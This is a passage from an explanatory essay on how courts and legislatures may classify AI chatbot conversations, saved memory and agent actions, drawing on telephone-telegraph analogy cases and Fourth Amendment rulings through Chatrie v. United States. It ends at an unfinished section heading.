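# Forecasting how courts and legislatures will classify AI conversations, memory and agent actions

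## What it means to classify an AI interaction

Legal classification means placing a new thing in a legal category, which determines the rules that apply to it. Judges and lawmakers have done this with the telephone, email, cloud storage and social media. They are now classifying conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the information those services keep about their users, and the tasks the software carries out for them. Most of the decisions about AI so far are American.

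### One tenant, six questions

Suppose a tenant in an American city moves out and her landlord keeps the deposit. She asks a chatbot whether he may do that, and mentions that her dog ruined the bedroom carpet, though she has told the landlord it didn't. The service saves a note that she owns a dog and is in a dispute over a deposit. Three weeks later she tells an AI agent to file a small-claims form on the county court's website. The agent uses the saved note to fill in the form, gets the move-out date wrong, and submits the form after she taps to approve it. Meanwhile, the landlord has told the police that the refrigerator is missing.

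The tenant is invented, but the parts of the story resemble real events. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had an OpenAI agent help fill out a document for an insurance broker; the agent found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. In *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, Arshad (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude.

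The tenant's case raises at least six questions, and a different body of law governs each.

| Question | Competing classifications | What turns on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the landlord's lawyer get the chat? | A confidential step toward legal advice, or a disclosure to an outside company | Whether she must hand over her own admission about the carpet |
| Can the police get it from the company without a warrant? | A private communication, or a business record | Whether a judge must first find probable cause, or a subpoena will do |
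| Whose is the saved note? | The tenant's papers, or the company's records | Who can object to a demand for it, and who controls its deletion |
| Who answers for wrong advice in the chatbot's reply? | Someone else's words passed along, the company's own speech, or a product | Whether she can sue the company, and whether she must prove fault or only a defect |
| Did the agent enter the court's website lawfully? | The tenant's visit, or the AI company's visit | Whether the site's operator can invoke anti-hacking law, and against whom |
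| Does the wrong date bind the tenant? | Her own act, done with a tool, or an error by someone else | Who bears the cost of the mistake |

What an AI chat "is" in law depends on the rule being applied, so an answer in one row does not carry over to the next. A judge could require the police to get a warrant for the chat because it is a private communication, and still order the tenant to give it to the landlord's lawyer because the tenant was talking to a company's software and not to a lawyer.

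### Conversation, memory and agent

An *AI conversation* is the prompts a person gives an AI system and the replies it returns. On the screen it looks like an exchange of messages, but no second person takes part. The user's text travels to the provider's computers, a model there computes a reply, and the provider stores both. OpenAI keeps this content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. The user's device holds little of it. In the ChatGPT app for Apple computers, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, chats stay in the user's account, while the machine itself may store such things as their titles. (A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer raises few of these questions, because no company receives the text.)

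A saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or, on a workplace account, until the employer's retention policy removes it. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent erasure within 30 days, unless it has already stripped the chat of identifying details or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A subpoena can trigger the legal exception. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to hold data for as long as the legal obligation lasts, even if the user has asked for deletion. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

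OpenAI lets a limited number of its staff and contractors open user content, including conversations, for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that the company also uses software to scan chats for signs of danger and pass them to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. A lawyer who wants the chat disclosed will argue that the tenant gave it to a company whose employees may read it. Her own lawyer will answer that giving a few people access under confidentiality duties is very different from making the chat public.

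*AI memory* is what a service keeps about a user between conversations: saved chats, facts the user asked it to keep, and facts the system inferred. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the service stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting the conversation about the carpet does not automatically delete the note about the dog. The tenant probably thinks of the note as part of the chat, but to remove the information she must delete the memory, the original chat and any other copy, such as an uploaded file. The "Don't mention this again" control only makes the system refer to the fact less often and does not delete the source.

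Some AI systems also store information they infer about a user. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and, if the user has connected them, on outside sources such as a Gmail account. Its newer memory system continually rewrites a summary of what seems relevant. The user can read and correct that summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out some of what the system can use. The system may therefore contain a sentence about the tenant that she didn't write or ask for and cannot see. Whether that sentence is hers in any legal sense is a harder question than whether her typed words are. Companies already make this kind of distinction in contracts. For example, OpenAI sells healthcare organizations a version of ChatGPT with an agreement that covers patient data but excludes the newer memory feature.

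An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out steps such as browsing, buying or sending messages for a user. To apply the law of computer access, one must establish whose computer sends the request to the website, and arrangements differ. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer in the company's data centres. A task can continue there after the user has switched off their phone. When a site asks for a login, the agent stops and the user types a password into a secure form that the model cannot see. The agent then continues in the signed-in session, which remains available for later tasks until it expires. The browser also signs each request cryptographically. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a website's operator can verify that the visitor comes from ChatGPT, and admit or block it.

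Other agents work from the user's own machine. ChatGPT can also fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Anthropic gives Claude a built-in browser that is separate from the user's own but saves its logins on the user's computer for future sessions. If the tenant uses an agent on her laptop, the county court's server may receive nearly the same request as if she were typing, whereas the cloud browser sends a signed request from a company's computer. A court might well treat the two differently, even though she asked for the same thing both times.

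An agent's design also affects who counts as the author of its actions. OpenAI says the cloud browser is meant to ask for confirmation before any step that is hard to reverse or that creates a legal or financial commitment. Somebody will therefore cite the tenant's tap on "approve" as evidence against her when the wrong date is discovered. The newest agents also begin some tasks unasked, so a user can consent to an action that was the agent's idea. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

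### How many people this concerns

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 it extended them to Europe and to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to company figures that DoNews relays from Bloomberg (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). The company reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

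The visible court record is tiny by comparison. The Washington Post searched public records and local news and found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot. The true number must be higher, since police and civil litigants do not have to present in court everything they obtain. OpenAI reported disclosing data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Still, anyone predicting how judges will treat AI conversations has at most a few dozen decisions to work from, most of them by trial judges.

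### How courts and legislatures classify

A court can classify something like AI memory only when someone brings a case in which the answer matters, and it rules on the facts and arguments of that case. The judge looks for earlier decisions on similar facts and asks whether they are similar enough for the same rule to apply, so engineering details can change the result. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a panel at a 2026 conference of privacy professionals, where lawyers argued that the Constitution should protect a user's chats from warrantless searches. They also warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where the user relies on layers of agents and outside plug-ins, because so many companies may then have access to the data.

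Legislatures classify by writing definitions. A statute can create a category that no court would have reached by analogy, and it covers everyone in the jurisdiction from the day it takes effect, even if no one has sued. But drafters have to choose the words before they know how the technology will develop, so judges often have to apply those words to things the drafters never saw. An example is the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 American statute on when providers may or must disclose users' stored communications. The panelists in Perkins Coie's account thought that many chatbots probably fit its definitions, but conceded that a court could conclude otherwise because the definitions are technical and dated.

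The weight of a judge's answer depends on the court. The American federal system has three levels. The 94 trial courts, called district courts, hear evidence and decide cases first. Within them, magistrate judges handle many warrant applications and disputes over evidence. A district court's ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may find it persuasive. The next level consists of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit. When one of them issues a precedential opinion, every district court in its circuit must follow it, but courts elsewhere may disagree, sometimes for years. The Supreme Court binds everyone on federal law, but it chooses only about sixty cases a year from several thousand requests. Each state also has its own courts, and the state's highest court has the last word on state law, which covers much of what matters to the tenant, including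 most contract and injury claims.

Only the *holding* of an opinion, the legal conclusion the court needed to decide the case, is binding. Lawyers call everything else dictum. Suppose a judge orders the tenant to hand over her chat because she consulted software on her own initiative, and adds that the result might differ if a lawyer had told her to use it. The added remark is dictum because no lawyer had told her to use it, so another judge is free to ignore it. News reports of AI rulings regularly miss the difference between holding and dictum. Dicta are still somewhat useful to a forecaster because they show how a judge is inclined to think, and because lower courts are reluctant to ignore a considered remark by the Supreme Court.

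The stage of the case matters as much. When a defendant asks the judge early on to dismiss the suit, the judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true. A refusal to dismiss means only that the claim could succeed if the plaintiff proves those facts. A plaintiff may ask for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that stops the other side's conduct while the case goes on. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

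A finding that a party is "likely to win" is a prediction, which the judge makes quickly and on partial evidence. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a trial court's findings at the preliminary-injunction stage do not bind it at trial, so the same judge can rule the other way a year later. An appeals court can also suspend the order in the meantime, or the parties can settle before a final judgment. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a suit over an AI agent that shops on Amazon's website, is known chiefly for preliminary rulings of this kind. They are evidence of how judges see agents, but weaker evidence than a final judgment affirmed on appeal.

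### What a legal forecast has to specify

A usable forecast specifies the question, the body that will decide it, the deadline, and what would count as an answer. One example is whether, by December 31, 2028, a federal court of appeals will hold in a precedential opinion that attorney-client privilege does not cover a conversation that a client had with a consumer chatbot without a lawyer's direction. Anyone can score a forecast on that question by checking the opinions published by that date. A prediction that "courts will protect AI conversations" is too vague to score, because almost any outcome could be made to fit it.

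A question like this has two uncertain parts. The court has to reach the issue in time, and it then has to rule in the stated direction. The probability of "yes" is the product of the two:

P(yes by the date) = P(a ruling by the date) × P(that direction, given a ruling)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a ruling by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that any such ruling would deny the privilege, should put the chance of a denial by that date at 24%. The other 76% is a 70% chance of no ruling and a 6% chance of a ruling that upholds the privilege. A low forecast can therefore come from someone who is quite sure what the law will turn out to be and doubts only that a court will rule in time.

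The forecaster also has to decide in advance how to count ambiguous outcomes. Appeals courts often decide a case on a narrower ground, send it back for more facts, or issue a non-precedential opinion. In the example all of these count as "no", and a forecaster who wants them to count differently has to write that into the question. For legislation, the forecaster has to specify whether the question is about passage, signature or the date the duties take effect, because a bill may clear committee but never reach a floor vote, a governor may veto a bill that passes, and a legislature may postpone a law it has already passed.

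## Reasoning by analogy: was the telephone a telegraph?

When no rule mentions a new technology, a judge usually compares it with something the rules do mention. Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) describes three steps in which the judge sees a similarity between an earlier case and the present one, states the rule inherent in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the present one. Levi considers the first step the key one, and thinks a later judge has a good deal of freedom in it because she may treat as decisive a fact that the earlier judge thought irrelevant.

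Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, describes the same process in more detail. A "source" case has features x, y and z, and the law treats it in a known way. The new "target" case shares x and y but has another feature, q, instead of z. The judge needs a principle that explains how the law treats the source case. If that principle also covers the target, the law treats the target the same way. Sunstein considers choosing the principle the hardest step, since it determines whether the missing z or the extra q matters.

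A New York case from 1896 shows how much can depend on that choice. A thief broke into a passenger's cabin on an overnight steamboat and stole his money. The company would have owed him nothing under the law on railway sleeping cars, but he could recover under the law on inns. The court applied the law on inns, as Schauer (2009) recounts in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A steamboat carries people along a route, as a train does, and gives them a room with a door, as an inn does. Because the boat physically resembled both, the court needed some view of why innkeepers have to make good their guests' losses to decide which resemblance should count.

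Sceptics conclude that judges pick a rule on grounds of policy or principle and only then present the choice as a resemblance. In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander (1996) calls analogical reasoning in law a "fantasy". Schauer and Spellman, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, reply that people often see a similarity first, but that training and experience shape what they see. A forecaster who agrees with the sceptics will study which outcome a judge is likely to favour. One who agrees with Schauer and Spellman will pay more attention to the categories lawyers already use, because a judge looking at a chatbot is likely to notice a "third party" or a "business record" before anything an engineer would point out.

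### London, 1880

Alexander Graham Bell made his telephone public in 1876. By then the British Post Office had a statutory monopoly on sending telegrams, and when a private company began to offer telephone service in London, the government sued. The dispute, *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880), depended on how an 1869 Act defined a telegraph. The definition included "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals".

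The company argued that Parliament could not have meant a device that nobody had yet invented. The telegraphs of 1869 worked by interrupting a current to produce clicks in Morse code, whereas the telephone carried a human voice by an entirely new process. The eminent physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the company. In *Legal Testimony* (1880), he swore that he had written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and had never meant it to include Bell's or Edison's instrument.

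Mr Justice Stephen held that the telephone was a telegraph. He agreed that no one in Parliament had been thinking of telephones, but held that its words were broad enough to cover later discoveries. He also considered the legislation's purpose. An earlier Act, of 1863, had given telegraph companies power to open streets, put up posts and hang wires over highways. A company needs those powers because it runs wires, whatever instrument it attaches to the ends of them, and Stephen thought it absurd to make the powers depend on the instrument.

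### Richmond, 1899

The American dispute was about telephone poles in Richmond, Virginia. The Southern Bell Telephone & Telegraph Company had put them up under a city permit of 1884. Ten years later the city revoked the permit, and it then ordered the company to obtain a new one on the city's terms or remove the poles, with a fine of up to $100 a day for each pole left standing. Southern Bell replied that it did not need the city's consent because it was a telegraph company under an 1866 Act of Congress. The Act allowed telegraph companies to build lines along the country's "post roads", a term that later came to include ordinary public roads.

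Two lower courts accepted that the Act covered telephone companies, although the second held that the city could still regulate the poles. The Supreme Court reversed them on the Act's coverage in *Richmond v. Southern Bell* (1899, reproduced on FindLaw). Justice Harlan conceded that Congress might well have included telephones had it known of them, but he reasoned that in 1866 it knew only of the telegraph and could not have meant anything else by the word "telegraph". He also quoted an 1887 opinion by Attorney General Garland, who thought the government would get nothing useful from telephone companies in return for rights of way. Congress had granted those rights to telegraph companies in exchange for privileges such as priority for government messages, but officials sent nearly all their long-distance messages in writing, and a telephone line carried only speech.

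Harlan's other reason was practical. Unlike a telegraph company, which needs a few lines between cities, a telephone company wants a wire into every house. If the Act covered telephones, Southern Bell might be able to fill every street in Richmond with poles against the city's wishes. Harlan refused to infer that Congress had taken so much control from local government. If Congress wanted to take that control, he wrote, "let it do so in plain words".

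Southern Bell's lawyers had cited the Edison case. Harlan answered that it concerned different statutes, and he dismissed four or five American decisions for the same reason. His answer is partly right, since Parliament had written a broad definition and Congress had used only the word "telegraph". But the two judges agreed on nearly all the facts, including that the lawmakers had not foreseen the telephone. They disagreed about which features mattered, with Stephen focusing on the wire and Harlan on the message and the number of poles.

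The telephone company lost in London, where it argued that a telephone was not a telegraph, and in Richmond, where it argued the opposite. Each time, the public authority that already controlled the business or the streets won. Two cases prove little, but these two support the sceptics, because someone who asked only which side a judge would be reluctant to disturb would have predicted both results.

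### What followed

In Britain the Post Office licensed the private companies and took a share of their revenue, and in 1912 it took over most of the telephone system. The ruling was treated as a general rule well before 1912. When a member of Parliament asked in 1898 whether a telephone counted as a telegraph for purposes other than the monopoly, a Treasury minister quoted the judgment and called its words "very wide", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 March 1898*. In *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* (1909), the House of Lords still used the 1869 Act to decide which telephone lines fell within the monopoly. It exempted a line between two buildings with the same owner, but not a line between different owners.

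Courts kept using Stephen's way of reading statutes after the monopoly ended. A 1990 Act regulating human embryos defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to create embryos by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court of Appeal applied the Edison case and held that the Act covered cloned embryos. The House of Lords affirmed the decision in 2003.

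In the United States the answer depended on the statute. State courts had held before 1899 that a telephone company could incorporate under a telegraph law, be taxed as a telegraph company, or use a telegraph company's power to take land. The New Jersey court reasoned, much as Stephen had, that the two systems differed only in the apparatus at the ends of the wire. *Richmond* did not overrule these cases, because it interpreted only the federal Act. Lawyers continued to treat the two industries as one subject with exceptions. A treatise by Jones (1906), for example, covers both and opens with lists of their similarities and differences. In 1910 Congress explicitly named both telephone and telegraph companies when it put them under the federal commission that regulated railways.

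### Why first analogies last or fail

Schauer distinguishes an analogy from a binding precedent. Lawyers choose analogies that help their arguments, whereas a precedent can force a judge to reach a result the judge thinks is wrong. The first comparison to win on appeal therefore has an advantage regardless of its quality.

Economists and political scientists call this effect *path dependence*, meaning that where a process ends up depends on where it began. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three versions. In the first, from economics, each use of a rule makes the next use cheaper and a change more expensive, because people have drafted contracts and built businesses around the rule. In the second, from biology, short bursts of change interrupt long stable periods. In the third, the order in which questions come up determines the answer.

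The order of cases alone can do this. Suppose three judges on an appeals court must decide whether AI chats are like letters, business records or diaries. The first judge ranks the options letter, record, diary. The second ranks them record, diary, letter, and the third diary, letter, record. If the first case requires a choice between letters and records, letters win by two votes to one. By the same margin, records would beat diaries and diaries would beat letters. No option beats both of the others, so if the judges then feel bound by their first decision, the law depends on which two options they happened to compare first.

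Precedent may also keep judges from noticing that conditions have changed. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that a judge who sees nothing new in a case need not justify the old rule again.

The weakness of path dependence as a forecasting tool is that almost any surviving rule fits it. A rule may have survived because changing it would have been disruptive, or simply because it was a good rule. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* also points out that legal systems sometimes break with their past, and suggests that the room for change depends on how "embedded" an approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. Forecasters can check this in advance. In Wisconsin, for example, a telephone company had already incorporated under the telegraph statute when a court had to decide whether it could. The court ruled that it could; the opposite ruling would have made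 the company illegal and cost its shareholders heavily.

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that judges do respond to new facts when they rule on police searches. The Fourth Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches and seizures. Kerr argues that when technology makes evidence much harder for the government to get, the Supreme Court generally lowers the amendment's protection to restore the earlier balance, and when technology makes evidence much easier to get, the Court raises it (quoted in the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine*, 2020). He adds that judges do this well only if they wait. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr has more recently pointed to two decisions, on searches of mobile phones and on phone-location records,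 as proof that the Court has now adopted equilibrium-adjustment as its method.

Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases and gives little help with the hardest ones. It may not help with AI chats, because a judge who wants to restore a balance has to know what it was before. If people used to keep to themselves the thoughts they now type into chatbots, the police have gained a great deal of new evidence, and under Kerr's theory courts should give more protection. But the tenant whose landlord kept her deposit might once have asked a neighbour for advice, and the police could always question the neighbour, so in her case little has changed. The theory also applies only to the government's power to investigate, so it does not help decide whether a chatbot's maker must pay for bad advice.

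Early rulings are decisive under path dependence but provisional under equilibrium-adjustment. A remark of Levi's suggests that path dependence is likelier to hold for statutes and equilibrium-adjustment for constitutions. Once a court has interpreted a statute, later courts tend to keep that interpretation even if it was mistaken, on the theory that the legislature has accepted it by staying silent. With a constitution, judges can always go back to the text and start again. An early decision on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots should therefore be harder to dislodge than an early decision on the Fourth Amendment.

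A third body of work concerns metaphors. Levi, following Judge Cardozo, warned that a metaphor starts by freeing thought and ends by enslaving it. In *Gore, Gibson, and Goldsmith* (2002), Jonathan Blavin and Glenn Cohen traced three successive images of the internet in court opinions and legal commentary: an information superhighway, a separate world called cyberspace, and an extension of physical space. In *Cyberspace as Place and the Tragedy of the Digital Anticommons* (2003), Dan Hunter argued that people who think of a website as a place soon think of it as land, and then see an unwelcome visitor as a trespasser. He feared that owners would restrict access to so much of the internet that nobody could use it well.

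Mark Lemley shared the worry but doubted that the metaphor made the result inevitable. In *Place and Cyberspace* (2003), he pointed out that courts could notice how the internet differs from land, and that even land law allows for public streets and other limits on owners. The California Supreme Court reached a similar view that year in *Intel v. Hamidi*. A former employee had sent thousands of Intel's workers emails criticizing the company, and Intel called this a trespass on its computers. The court ruled for him 4–3 because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor slowed them down. It compared the computers to telephones and fax machines, which are personal property, and declined to treat them as land.

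It is hard to show that a metaphor caused a particular ruling. A judge may decide first and add the metaphor while writing the opinion, and a study that collects opinions containing metaphors will miss the judges who reached the same result without one. The safer inference is that a metaphor matters most when it brings in a body of legal rules, as "trespass" does and "superhighway" does not.

### Sticky and misleading analogies

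A *sticky* analogy is one that courts keep applying after the facts that supported it have changed. A forecaster can test for one by finding the fact that the first court gave as its reason, establishing when that fact stopped being true, and looking for a later ruling that still depends on the comparison. For example, a court might hold that chats are like business records because the company's staff can read them. If the company then encrypts the chats so that no employee can read them, and an appeals court ten years later still calls them business records for the old reason, the analogy is sticky.

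In 1909 the Edison ruling was 29 years old, but it was durable rather than sticky, meaning that it had lasted because its facts had not changed. Stephen had relied on the fact that telephones sent information by electricity along wires, and they still did.

A *misleading* analogy produced results that someone with authority later overruled, repealed or abandoned. The reversal must distinguish the new thing from the old one. Parliament's ending of the state telephone monopoly in the 1980s does not count against Stephen, because it changed telecommunications policy generally and did not decide that telephones had never been telegraphs. The Supreme Court's 1928 ruling that tapping a telephone was not a search does count as misleading, because the Court abandoned it in 1967. The ruling had decided cases for decades by then, so an analogy can be both sticky and misleading.

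The second test needs a deadline, because without one any analogy could still turn out to be misleading one day. A forecaster can score whether a ruling is overruled or reversed by statute within ten years. No court ruling on a chatbot has passed this test, because none is ten years old yet.

### One chat, five analogies

Each comparison below fits some aspect of the chat in which the tenant asked about her deposit and admitted what her dog had done to the carpet. The table simplifies the usual American rules and assumes an ordinary civil suit over the deposit.

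| The chat as | What fits | If the police want it | If the landlord's lawyer wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed letter | She sent text through a company's system | They need a warrant to open it in the post, but the recipient may hand it over | She must produce her copy if it is relevant |
| A diary | No other person took part | They need a warrant to search her home for it | She must produce the relevant entries |
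| A telephone call | It was a live exchange | They need a wiretap order to listen in, and afterwards there is usually no recording | She must answer questions about it under oath |
| A talk with a friend | She confided something and got advice | The friend may simply tell them | A subpoena can make the friend testify |
| A library search | She was looking something up | Most states' library laws require a subpoena or court order | A court order may release the search, which shows a topic and not a confession |

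The choice of comparison matters a lot to the police but little to the landlord, whose lawyer can find out about the carpet under four of the five. The exception is the library search, which is the weakest fit because people do not normally tell a library catalogue about incidents in their own lives. The tenant would need a comparison that is not in the table, such as a consultation with a lawyer, to keep her admission from the landlord.

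Even a single comparison can support both sides. If the chat is a letter, the AI company might be the postal service that carries it, in which case the police need a warrant. But the company's model also reads the message and writes the answer, which makes the company look more like the letter's addressee, who is free to show it to the police. A prosecutor could therefore accept the tenant's analogy and still win by arguing that the company was the addressee.

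The company would like to be treated like the postal service when the police ask for chats, and like a library when a user sues over a wrong answer, since a library is not usually liable for mistakes in its books. It can argue both, in different courts and under different statutes, much as the telephone industry did in London and Richmond.

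## Privacy against the state when a company holds the record

The tenant's landlord has told the police that a refrigerator is missing, so a detective may want to know what she told the chatbot about her move. Whether he needs a warrant to get the chat from the company depends on whether getting it would be a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". To get a warrant, he must show *probable cause*, a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime.

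The legal meaning of "search" has changed several times since people began conducting private affairs over companies' equipment, most recently on June 29, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. The case was about phone locations, but lawyers on both sides will cite it in disputes over chatbots.

### Wires, bank records and dialled numbers

In the 1920s, federal agents investigating Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle, tapped telephone lines without a warrant. They placed the taps in the streets near the suspects' homes and in the basement of an office building, without entering any suspect's home or office. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the wiretapping was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the wires were no more part of a suspect's house than the highways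 they ran beside. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, saw no real difference between a private call and a sealed letter. He conceded that the framers could not have imagined a wiretap, but thought they had meant to protect people from unjustified government intrusion by any means.

Courts followed Taft's comparison with highways for 39 years, until *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on bets. Under *Olmstead* this was not a search, because the agents had not entered the booth. The Court dropped the requirement of a physical intrusion, because the Amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts took their test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, under which the government carries out a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person actually expects and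 that society accepts as reasonable.

Two decisions in the 1970s limited the new test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents had obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the banks the information and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police suspected Michael Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her, so they had the telephone company record the numbers he dialled from home. Smith argued that only automatic switching equipment had received the numbers. The Court answered that he would once have given them to a human operator, and that the company's decision to automate made no constitutional difference.

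Under the *third-party doctrine*, the rule of these two cases, a person has no constitutional privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else. Read broadly, the rule would cover almost everything people keep online. But the device in *Smith* recorded only the numbers dialed. *Katz* still protected what callers said, even though a telephone company carried the conversation.

### Email, phones and location

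The first important ruling on email was *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators looking into fraud had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had needed one. The court compared the provider to the post office and the telephone company. The provider was only an intermediary, whereas the bank in *Miller* was the intended recipient of its customer's information and used it in its own business.

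Warshak's provider had reserved a right to look at customers' emails in some circumstances, but the court thought this did not defeat his privacy claim. It left open whether the result would change if a provider told customers it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their mail. The emails stayed in evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act. The ruling binds courts in only four states, and the Supreme Court never took up the question, but the largest email providers soon insisted on warrants nationwide.

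When the police arrest someone, they normally need no warrant to search whatever the person is carrying. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply that rule to the contents of a mobile phone, which holds vastly more information about its owner's life than a wallet does.

In 1983 the Court allowed officers to follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone could see the car on the public road. By 2012 five justices thought that long-term satellite tracking was different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from wireless carriers, which log the antennas that a phone connects to. The Court held, 5–4, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because the records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers. It also reasoned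 that customers did not truly "share" the records, since a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one. The majority called the decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

### The robbery in *Chatrie*

On May 20, 2019, a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. With no other leads, the police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. At the time, Google kept a record called Location History for users who had switched it on, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

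Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. The officers then picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie. After prosecutors charged him, he asked the trial court to exclude the data.

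The trial judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel held that no search had occurred, and the full Fourth Circuit divided 7–7 on that question. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether the good-faith exception applied.

Six justices held that the police had carried out a search. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined Justice Kagan's opinion, so its reasoning has a five-justice majority and binds the lower courts. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

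The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that protection had never depended on how much officers learn. In *Katz* the agents had recorded only 18 minutes. She also thought that a short extract is a poor measure of the power police have when they can go back to a record of everyone's movements and choose the hours they want. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that whether officers are searching cannot depend on what they find, because they cannot know that beforehand.

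The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data, since Location History was optional and, by the government's count, only about a third of Google's account holders used it. The U.S. Supreme Court found that Google had repeatedly urged users to turn the feature on and had warned Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often it would log their position or that the police might obtain the log. Kagan also reasoned more broadly that sending an email, uploading a photograph and adding a calendar entry all take a deliberate step too, and that people carry smartphones to do such things. She concluded that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

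Kagan thought Location History belonged more to the user than the records in *Carpenter* did. Few people know that carriers log which antennas their phones connect to, whereas Google's users looked up where they had eaten or travelled and could edit the entries. She compared the data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. The case did not involve email, so her remarks about it are strictly dictum, though five justices supported them.

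The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps were invalid, because the officers chose whom to examine further without returning to a judge. Chatrie himself will probably not benefit from the ruling. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will keep the evidence admissible. The day after the decision, the justices vacated two other geofence rulings, from the Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court, and ordered both courts to reconsider, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

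Alito, joined on this point by Thomas, thought the Court should not have decided the case. He noted that in 2025 Google had moved Location History onto users' devices and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, with Barrett's support, he compared Google to the bank in *Miller*, a business partner that used the customer's information for its own purposes. Writing only for himself, he warned that the majority's approach had no clear limit and asked whether the police would next need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Venmo payments or Google searches. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered all three.

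None of the five opinions in the case mentions artificial intelligence. Alito's example of a search history is the closest thing in them to a chatbot conversation.

### Does the reasoning extend to a chat?

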